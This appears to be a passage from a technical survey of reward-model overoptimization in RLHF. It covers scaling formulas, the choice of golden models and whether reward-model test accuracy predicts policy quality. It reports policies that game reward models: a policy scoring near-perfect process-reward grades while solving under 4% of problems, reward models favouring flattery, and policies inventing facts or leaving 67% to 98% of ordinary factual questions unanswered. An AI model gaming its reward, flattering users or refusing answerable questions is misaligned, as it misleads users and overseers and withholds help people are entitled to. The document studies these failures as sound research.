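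$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast golden reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the golden reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance a policy can move before golden reward falls and the height of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near that point. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across the two methods.

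The value of $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically with the reward model's number of parameters, so the researchers could predict the peak for one size from the others. They also chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats), and the formula extrapolated well.

They found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score. This limits what a developer can do with the curves, because that score is the one a developer can see. Estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for human preference would require human judgments at several levels of optimization.

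Gao and colleagues also ran an early test of whether a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well it holds up under optimization. They suspected that two reward models with the same loss would hold up equally well, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data, but they describe their evidence as weak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

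### How much more preference data buys

More data raised golden reward, but the coefficients did not vary as regularly with data as they did with model size. Four years later, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a formula for the effect of data and tested it with a much larger golden model.

Their theory treats a language model's task as choosing from a large stock of possible responses. Each response has a golden reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. The preference data consist of $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from an initial policy that is blind to reward and so earns $\mu$ on average. However cleverly one uses the data,

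$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two separate limits. For the limit set by $K$, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

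$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit set by the data depends on how many responses were compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one yields $\mu$ on average. The best conceivable policy therefore picks the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the highest of $N$ such draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. Adding 1 to $2pM$ accounts for the option of choosing a response the data don't cover.

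A construction in the same paper uses all $M$ comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses completely, then picks the best suitable one. Since $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log 2M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when the data and the divergence budget are large. Bradley-Terry label noise doesn't change the form of the result, though more data may be needed before it applies.

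Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the golden model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest golden gain at any $n$. They fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the gains of ten reward models at a time. $R^2$ was between 0.970 and 0.992 with noiseless labels and between 0.947 and 0.963 with noisy labels.

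Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase. If one ignores the intercept $a$, the predicted peak gain grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{6.40}} \approx 1.40$$

or about 40%. Doubling the gain would require raising $M$ to its fourth power, which from 600 comparisons means about 130 billion.

These figures are rough, because the fits do have an intercept and $p$ is unknown. The bound rises by 37% over this range if $p = 1$, but doubles if $p = 0.005$. The experiment gives weak evidence that $p$ is small. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a $K$ of about 8 nats, so with $p = 1$ the bound would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons, whereas the measured gains kept growing far beyond that. The evidence is weak because a trained reward model extracts less from its data than the bound allows.

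The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence for the square root than it appears. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about as well (0.990 against 0.992 for noiseless best-of-n), and over this range the two functions are close to linear functions of each other. With noiseless labels, the larger reward models did favour the square root. The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Adding comparisons on the same prompts instead might produce a different curve. The researchers also trained no policies, and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses. Finding the peak required golden scores, so a developer without them could not stop at the same point.

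### Choosing the golden model

Most studies make the golden model, which stands in for human preference, much larger than the reward models they train on its labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that no reward model can represent human preference exactly, and that a small model learning from a large one faces a similar mismatch. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also cites the gap in size to justify its 7B golden model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8B Skywork reward model as the golden model for policies of up to 1.5B parameters, but switches to GPT-4.1 Nano for policies of 2.8B and 3B, arguing that the golden model must be more capable than the reward model. A larger golden model is harder to imitate, but whether its scores resemble human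 judgments depends on the data behind it.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured how often their golden model agreed with readers. The model is a 32B language model fine-tuned to pick the better of two stories written by Reddit users, and it chose the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. It then rated stories that policies had written under optimization, but nobody had measured its agreement with readers on those stories.

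Researchers also have to decide how much noise the labels should contain. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, having found that random ones gave noisier results. Coste and colleagues also ran their experiments with a random 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among real annotators. Under best-of-n, averaging the scores of several reward models prevented overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Random flipping reverses labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones. Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, mostly on close pairs, where people would also be expected to disagree. Adding noise to the test labels as well limits test accuracy, so a perfect reward model scores 75% when 25% of those labels are flipped.

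The remaining choice is how closely the golden model is related to the reward models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from three families of language model and averaged the scores of two golden models, each from a different one of those families.

| Study | Golden model | Reward models trained on its labels | Label noise | Same base family? |
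|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, GPT-3 | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 | None | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | 7M to 1.3B, Pythia | None, or 25% flipped | No |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama | 0.6B to 4B, Qwen3 | None, or Bradley-Terry | No |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B, Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B, Qwen3 | None added | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of 8B, Qwen3 and Llama | 1B to 1.7B, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo 2 | None added | In part |

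Wang and colleagues found that reward models overrated responses from policies of their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to the golden score. This bias was present before any optimization and barely grew with best-of-n. A golden model might well have the same kind of bias, in which case a study comparing policies from different families would overrate any from the golden model's own family.

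In all five studies, the reward models also learn from the golden model's labels. This imitates RLHF, but it means that any quirk of the golden model counts as correct in the training data, the accuracy test and the policy's final score.

### How the substitute misleads

A golden model is itself a learned reward model, with the same faults that the study is meant to investigate in other reward models. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The reward model's top choice among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a golden score of 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 samples was a definition of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which had a golden score of 0.55. A person who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge, so on this one prompt the golden score rose while the answer got worse.

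The risk that a policy will exploit the golden model's errors is greatest when it optimizes that model directly, as the policy in the denominator of NDR does. The "possible gain" may therefore include gain that no reader would notice. This distorts the NDR values but not their order, because they all have the same denominator.

Output that looks poor to a person can also get high golden scores. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues inspected, 94% of the stories from the policy's top-rated stage began with the same line. The golden model compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts.

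Errors that the golden model shares with the reward models are harder to find, because both scores rise together and the result looks like a success. Flattery is a plausible example of such an error. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions to which the user had suggested an answer. All five showed a significant tendency to favour agreement with the user, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. If a golden model has this tendency, a policy that learns to flatter will appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to the real world.

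How much the small and golden reward models share a bias has to be checked separately for each bias. Wang and colleagues gave their policies factual questions that included a wrong suggestion. The small reward models gave about the same score whether or not the response adopted the suggestion, but the golden models scored responses that adopted it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so they could expose this fault.

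The same study shows that an average golden score can conceal large differences in how policies behave. Wang and colleagues chose two reward models with the same test accuracy, 79.8%, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama, and trained policies against each. The golden score showed the two to be about equally easy to exploit. For Qwen3 policies, 41% and 43% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in golden reward. But when asked about books, laws and towns that don't exist, the policies trained against the Qwen3 reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama one did so in only 17% to 30%, but they also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The prompts used for the golden scores rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, and a golden model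 can only detect faults that the evaluation prompts bring out.

Even a flawless golden model would be simpler than human preference, because it is one fixed function, whereas people disagree with one another and change their minds. Adding noise to the labels imitates this disagreement with random errors, although much of the disagreement presumably reflects lasting differences in what people want. Without added noise, the golden model's labels are also correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this difference the main limitation of their work, because a synthetic study leaves out the losses that follow from such choices. The study's estimates of overoptimization are therefore probably too low in this respect.

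### Repeating the study with another golden model

The best defence of the method is that developers mostly need comparisons. If a golden model overrates every policy by the same amount, the ranking of the policies is still correct, and so is any conclusion about which reward model to use. The defence fails when the golden model's errors favour one side of the comparison. A researcher can look for this by repeating the study with a different golden model and checking whether the conclusion holds.

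Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict with reward models that give only the verdict. The reasoning models agreed with the golden model more often on a fixed test set, yet in seven of eight matched settings the verdict-only models produced policies with a higher peak golden rating. This is weaker evidence against test accuracy as a predictor than it first appears, because the golden model was also verdict-only and came from the same Qwen3 family. The researchers acknowledge that part of the advantage could come from this similarity. As a check, they had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy. The verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%, which is compatible with either no advantage or a fair-sized one. The second model was another verdict-only Qwen3, so even a clear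 win would not have ruled out the effect of similarity.

Wang and colleagues built the check into their design by using two golden models, which had a correlation of 0.925 and agreed on 91.4% of 444 pairs. Two AI judges from the Gemma 4 series, unrelated to the policies, agreed with the averaged golden score on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. The finding that reward models overrate their own family held with either golden model alone. This is better evidence than a single golden model provides, but the two are less independent than their different base models suggest, because both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and presumably were trained on much the same preference data. A stronger repetition would change the training data as well as the base model. Wen and colleagues went further by using each of ten reward models as the golden model in turn.

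Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of golden reward with a different golden model, different reward models and different prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, golden reward rose and then levelled off without a clear fall. They attribute this to their use of a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in most runs. Loosening the penalty did produce a somewhat larger drop. In both studies, the reward model's score kept rising after golden reward stopped rising, so that pattern appears fairly robust, while the size of any later decline in golden reward depends on the set-up.

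Even when golden models agree, they may all share the same error. Detecting such an error requires human judgments, which few studies of overoptimization use. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work relies on synthetic settings, and adds a run without a golden model, rating policies by their win rates against one another. But it trains that run's reward model on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI models.

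*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) does use human ratings as the target. Starting with 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had already rated, it gives more weight to those that a reward model scores highly and forecasts how much the average human rating will rise. Adding a second-order term cut the forecast error by 27.1% for one reward model and 24.5% for an AI judge. The test covers only mild optimization on one dataset, so it cannot show whether human ratings eventually fall as golden scores do. The reward model is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses as the golden standard for its smaller policies.

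## Measuring how well test accuracy predicts policy performance

A golden model lets researchers check, at least in simulation, whether developers are right to choose the reward model with the highest test accuracy. Wen et al. (ICLR 2025) made ten reward models of varying quality and correlated their accuracy with the NDR of the policies they produced. They then tried different versions of the accuracy test to see which best predicted NDR.

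### Ten reward models and ninety pairs

To get reward models of varying quality, Wen and colleagues flipped different shares of the labels in the training data. They pooled eight public preference datasets and kept 112,400 comparisons after filtering, 7,052 of them for validation. They made ten versions of the training set this way and trained a reward model on each, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. Every label flipped in one version is also flipped in the versions with a larger share of flips, so versions with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped would differ on 15% of them.

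Each of the ten models serves in turn as the golden model, with the other nine as the reward models under study, which gives 90 pairs. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which both models in a pair score the same response higher. The comparisons come from RewardBench, a public benchmark, and the researchers used the same prompts to measure NDR. The initial policy is again the Llama model. The researchers optimized it with best-of-n, using 1,280 responses per prompt, and with PPO, using no KL penalty.

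Rotating the golden model saves a lot of compute because the same policies can be reused. For example, the policy trained against model 3 is used to compute the numerator of NDR when model 3 is being studied and the denominator when model 3 is golden. Ten PPO runs are therefore enough for all 90 pairs, and the researchers then only have to score every policy's responses with every reward model.

### How well accuracy predicted NDR

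| Relation between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (compares rankings) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation (counts pairs in the right order) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.656 means that ranking two randomly chosen cases by accuracy gives the right order about 83% of the time. For PPO, the figure is 73%.

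Mean reciprocal rank comes closest to the decision a developer makes. For each golden model, one takes the most accurate of the nine reward models, finds where its policy ranks among the nine, and averages 1/rank over the ten golden models. A perfect predictor would score 1 and a random pick about 0.31. Accuracy clearly beats chance, but the most accurate reward model often doesn't produce the best policy. If it had done so for six of the ten golden models, the average under best-of-n would be at least 0.644. The observed average is lower, so it did so for at most five. By the same arithmetic, it did so for at most four under PPO.

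Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which seems harsh for a coefficient of 0.75. Their more serious complaint is that reward models with nearly equal accuracy led to policies with quite different NDRs. Squaring the Pearson coefficients shows that a linear fit on accuracy accounts for 57% of the variance in NDR under best-of-n and 41% under PPO.

The researchers had expected best-of-n to be easier to predict because it is more localized and stable. It can only choose among responses that the initial policy generates, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses unlike any in the accuracy test. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this problem with a toy task where every action is a point in a square. The reward model is accurate on the initial policy's actions, but its accuracy falls quickly as training shifts the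 policy, and the true reward rises at first and then falls.

A KL penalty limits this shift, which ought to make PPO more predictable. When Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with the same ten reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. But mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40 and then 0.38, not far above chance. With a penalty, accuracy was better at predicting the overall ranking but worse at identifying the top performer, though the fall in mean reciprocal rank could be luck because it is based on only ten picks.

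The value without a penalty is a reason for caution. The 0.61 in the main experiment came from the same reward models, also without a penalty, yet the two values differ by 0.13. If nothing else changed, repeating the PPO runs caused that difference, which is almost as large as the gap between best-of-n and PPO.

### Which comparisons the test should contain

Wen and colleagues concluded that a good forecast of policy performance doesn't require sampling responses from the policy. RewardBench takes its responses from many models, whereas they built test sets from one model's responses at a time. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation between test accuracy and policy performance, 0.65 compared with 0.61 for the original benchmark. For best-of-n, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation, 0.64 compared with 0.75.

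The quality of the responses mattered more. The researchers sorted many responses to each prompt into bins by golden score, then drew the preferred and rejected responses from particular bins. Accuracy on comparisons of middling responses with poor ones predicted best-of-n performance well, while predicting PPO's performance required comparisons of top responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so its policies produce responses of high golden rank, and errors near the top matter more. This explanation is plausible for PPO but less convincing for best-of-n, because the top scorer among 1,280 responses also depends on how the reward model ranks the very best ones.

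How well accuracy predicts NDR also depends on the kind of prompt used to measure accuracy. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with NDR on mathematics prompts, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted NDR even on mathematics prompts (0.15), and accuracy on safety prompts predicted it better (0.31). The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another in PPO, where a single policy learns from all of them at once.

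Even rewording the test prompts can make accuracy a worse predictor of policy performance. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, either paraphrasing them or producing new prompts of the same kind. Accuracy still predicted best-of-n performance fairly well under paraphrase, but the Spearman correlation for PPO kept falling as the share of rewritten prompts grew. The mismatch between test and training prompts is much larger when a developer tests a reward model on a public benchmark and then trains a policy on the company's own prompts.

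### Five responses instead of two

With five responses per prompt, a test can use all ten pairs or measures based on the whole ranking. Wen and colleagues compared several such measures with accuracy on a single pair. The ranges show the spread over 64 resampled test sets.

| Measure | Spearman with NDR, best-of-n | Spearman with NDR, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
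| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Gain from picking the best of five | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| $\xi$ correlation | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Going from two responses to five raises the average correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03. The clearer benefit is reliability, since the spread between test sets falls by more than half. For best-of-n, the original RewardBench comparisons, with two responses each, reached 0.75, higher than anything in this table. How the responses are selected apparently matters more than whether there are two or five.

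The measure with the highest averages, $\xi$, has a trap. It lines up the $N$ responses from worst to best by golden reward and adds up how much the reward model's rank $R_{(i)}$ jumps between neighbours:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |R_{(i+1)} - R_{(i)}|}{N^2 - 1}$$

A perfect ranking of five responses and an exactly reversed one both have four jumps of one place, so both have a $\xi$ of 0.5. This did no harm here, presumably because none of the ten models ranked responses backwards, but a developer who relied on $\xi$ alone would not notice a model that did.

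Wen and colleagues also compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt, keeping the total number of responses fixed. More responses per prompt generally predicted NDR better, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The benefit also appeared when they replaced the Llama policy with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

Human labels usually cost more than machine-written responses, so the researchers then fixed the number of comparisons that annotators make. Their simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the gap in golden reward doubled, so when two responses differ by 1, they pick the better one 88% of the time. A sorting algorithm used these noisy choices to rank the responses to each prompt. Ranking five responses can take seven comparisons, enough to label seven prompts with two responses each. Even with comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt helped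 to predict best-of-n performance, but the benefit soon faded when the budget was small. They gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### Departures from the Gaussian prediction

Wen and colleagues found outliers when they compared their best-of-n results with the curve that the Gaussian noise model predicts. They also plotted golden reward against the amount of optimization for two of the golden models. Golden reward hardly fell with more optimization when the undamaged model was golden, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the other reward models when the golden model was the one trained on 15% flipped labels, even though some pairs in the two plots had similar accuracy.

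Independent noise cannot produce such a decline, so the researchers infer that other forms of Goodhart's law are involved. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which includes an "extremal" form, where a relation that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. The experiment does not show which form caused the decline.

The 90 NDR values give another reason to doubt the Gaussian model. If two models' scores are jointly normal, NDR under best-of-n equals their correlation, which is the same in both directions. Optimizing model 3 with model 7 as golden should therefore keep about the same share of the gain as optimizing model 7 with model 3 as golden. Wen and colleagues report no obvious symmetry in the NDR values, which are more extreme under PPO.

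The decline in golden reward is harder to explain in the case with 15% flipped labels. There the golden model is itself damaged, and the undamaged model is one of the reward models under study. When a policy optimized against the undamaged model loses golden reward, the cause may be the golden model's errors on unusual responses.

### What the design leaves uncertain

The 90 pairs provide much less evidence than 90 independent cases would. A single odd model affects 18 of them, nine as the golden model and nine as the model under study. Accuracy also stays the same when two models swap roles, so the 90 NDRs share only 45 accuracy values. Whenever the two NDRs for a value differ, two points on the scatter plot have equal accuracy but unequal outcomes. This source of scatter doesn't arise for a developer, because human preference and the reward model never swap roles.

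The ranges in the table don't reflect any of this, since the researchers resampled the test sets but kept the same ten models. With ten other models, the measures might have ranked in a different order, especially where the differences are small, such as 0.67 for five responses against 0.64 for two, or 0.65 for the policy's own responses against 0.61 for the original benchmark. Confidence intervals that account for the number of models would be much wider.

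Label flipping is also an unusually mild way to degrade a reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models on four public datasets with varying shares of flipped labels. Accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The predicted probabilities of the preferred responses moved towards 0.5, so the models mostly became less confident without reversing their judgments. Similarly, when *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary, average accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.757.

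Random flips give a policy much less to exploit than a consistent bias toward long or flattering answers would. The models also vary only in their share of flipped labels, so one with more flips is generally worse at everything, and accuracy should be unusually good at detecting that kind of difference. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 are therefore probably higher than they would be for reward models with systematic faults.

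The finding about calibration depends heavily on the experiment's design. Calibration error measures how far a reward model's confidence is from how often it is right. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels in one dataset lowered this error from 0.183 to 0.086, because it made the model less overconfident. If the same happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment, some of the worse reward models looked better calibrated. Calibration's failure to predict PPO performance could therefore well be specific to label flipping. For best-of-n, calibration would be an unreliable guide in any design, since doubling every score changes the model's confidence but not which response scores highest.

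Lower confidence also means smaller gaps between scores. When the researchers did not first put the scores on a common scale, their simulated annotators made more mistakes with a damaged golden model, which makes the fixed-budget test harder to interpret.

All ten reward models and the initial policy come from one language model, so NDR cannot reveal a blind spot that they all inherited. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the best-of-n analysis with reward models built on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and with reward models trained on growing portions of the data. The correlation was much lower for the models trained on different amounts of data. Wen and colleagues suggest that these models were too similar, and a narrow range of quality does weaken correlations. Developers often face the same problem because they are choosing among candidates that are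 all fairly good.

These problems least affect the claim that equally accurate reward models can produce policies that perform differently, because a few clear cases are enough to support it. Wen and colleagues also found such cases outside the simulation. They used various open reward models for best-of-32 sampling on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Higher accuracy on RewardBench correlated with better grades, but reward models of similar accuracy still led to noticeably different grades.

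### Reward models that differ in more than label noise

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, nearly repeat the reinforcement-learning half of the experiment with ordinary reward models. They used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, to train four language models against 13 existing reward models, with three runs for each combination. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the golden one. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in golden reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy modified to ignore harmless errors. They found similar trends with another golden model and with a GPT model as judge. Differences in algorithm and prompts may partly explain why the correlation is lower than 0.61, but we would also expect a lower correlation if label flipping makes prediction too easy.

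Other results vary widely, partly because the samples are small:

- In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies that PPO produced from them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best of these policies. Ranking the eight gives a Spearman correlation of about −0.29 for PPO and 0.44 for best-of-n.
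- *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that write a rationale before their verdict. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of training, but all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, so there was little variation to correlate.
- In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) gives a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results, close to Wen and colleagues' figures. With so few reward models, even that is only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.067). The outcome measure is textual similarity to a reference counsellor's reply, which is a rather thin notion of quality.
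- *Personalized RewardBench* gives Spearman correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO with its own benchmark, and 0.03 to 0.14 with two older ones. All of these are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six reward models, and with six models none of them is distinguishable from zero.

There is better evidence that matching prompts matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained policies against 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' performance, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained over 60%. Both comparisons used the same reward models and policies, so the difference must come from the test. The researchers designed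 CARE themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) supports using several responses per prompt, but suggests that adding responses may achieve little if they all resemble one another. Kim and colleagues gave 14 reward models mathematics problems and measured how far each model's score and the true share of correct answers drifted apart under best-of-n. A test that compared one correct solution with three incorrect ones explained 21% of the variance in this drift when the incorrect ones were restyled versions of a single response, and 92% when they came from different language models. This result is in some tension with Wen and colleagues' finding that the source of the responses matters little, although Wen and colleagues compared single sources with one another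 and Kim and colleagues compared single sources with a mixture.

### When higher accuracy appears to hurt

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to give long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they trained these reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps. In all three tasks and for three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

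The weak point is how Chen and colleagues measured success. They scored the policies with three further reward models, which they describe as highly accurate, but whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The most accurate reward models used for training reached 69%, 77% and 70%. The scoring models were therefore hardly better than the best training models, and they may have given low scores to policies that followed a training model where it was right and the scoring model was wrong. Chen and colleagues also looked for the top results among many checkpoints, which favours lucky measurements. A broad middle range of accuracy offers more chances for a lucky result than the single most accurate model does.

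Their explanation is also inconclusive. Compared with the most accurate reward models, the best-performing ones gave scores that were higher and more variable for relevance, higher and less variable for factuality, and lower and more variable for completeness. Chen and colleagues argue that each pattern suits its task, but an explanation that allows a different pattern for every task could fit almost any result.

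An error can nevertheless help in principle. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that training can get stuck on a mediocre response if the initial policy writes it much more often than the best one. In their simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these rewards first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response, where it stalled. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy learned the best response without stalling. An accuracy test would count that score as an error whenever it compared the mediocre response with a worse one and the reward model failed to prefer the mediocre one. A less accurate reward model can therefore train a policy faster, but the advantage depends on which response it underrates and how often the initial policy writes that response. This example gives no reason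 to expect moderate accuracy to be best in general.

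## Using tasks whose answers can be checked

A golden model is a learned reward model with its own faults. Researchers can avoid those faults by using tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, a program can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with an answer key, run unit tests on a piece of code, or confirm that a reply avoids the letter "u". The checker can then serve as the golden reward function, giving 1 to a correct response and 0 to a wrong one. Developers also train language models directly on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this method. In a validation study, researchers instead train the policy against the reward model and use the checker only to score the result.

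### An answer key as the golden reward function

An answer key makes NDR easy to compute for best-of-n. Let $a_0$ be the share of single responses that are correct, $a_r$ the share of problems on which the reward model's top choice among $n$ responses is correct, and $a_n$ the share on which at least one of the $n$ is correct. Optimizing the golden reward function finds a correct response whenever there is one, so

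$$\text{NDR} = \frac{a_r - a_0}{a_n - a_0}$$

Suppose a policy solves 40% of problems in one attempt and gets at least one of 16 attempts right on 80% of them. If the reward model picks a correct attempt on 60% of the problems, its NDR is 0.5.

The checker isn't trained on preference data, so it can't have picked up a bias toward confident prose from the same source as the reward model. *Reward Under Attack* describes a policy trained against a process reward model, which grades a solution step by step. The policy earned nearly perfect grades while answering less than 4% of the math problems correctly. A golden model with the same weakness as the process reward model might also have graded the policy highly.

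### RewardMATH

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, used correct answers to test whether the mathematics part of RewardBench predicts a reward model's performance. Each of its comparisons pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. People skip steps, so the correct solution is usually shorter, and a reward model that simply favors shorter solutions will pass. A 2025 follow-up by Kim and colleagues reports average lengths of 219 tokens for human solutions and 407 for machine-written ones.

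Their own benchmark, RewardMATH, removes this clue. GPT-4 rewrites the human solution step by step, and the reward model has to score it above nine wrong solutions from various language models. Random scoring would succeed 10% of the time. *AceMath* (2024) reports accuracies above 95% on the RewardBench problems, but about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. The models' ranking also changed. One small reward model near the top of RewardBench did worse on RewardMATH than the model ranked last on RewardBench, and the solutions it picked in best-of-$n$ soon got worse as $n$ grew.

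The researchers then optimized policies against the reward models and counted correct answers. RewardMATH scores had a strong positive correlation with the results, and RewardBench scores had only a weak one. The follow-up measures how well nearly the same design predicts overoptimization, using 1,024 responses per problem. It defines overoptimization as the area between the curve of the reward model's score and the curve of correct answers, divided by the area under the curve of correct answers. Tests with one correct and nine incorrect solutions explained 94% of the variance in this quantity for one policy model and 80% for another, compared with 3% and 1% for RewardBench's design.

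The test that best predicts overoptimization may not be the best predictor of policy quality. One design with an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for overoptimization had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for PPO results, while another design had an $r^2$ above 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on getting every comparison right. With only 14 reward models, though, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

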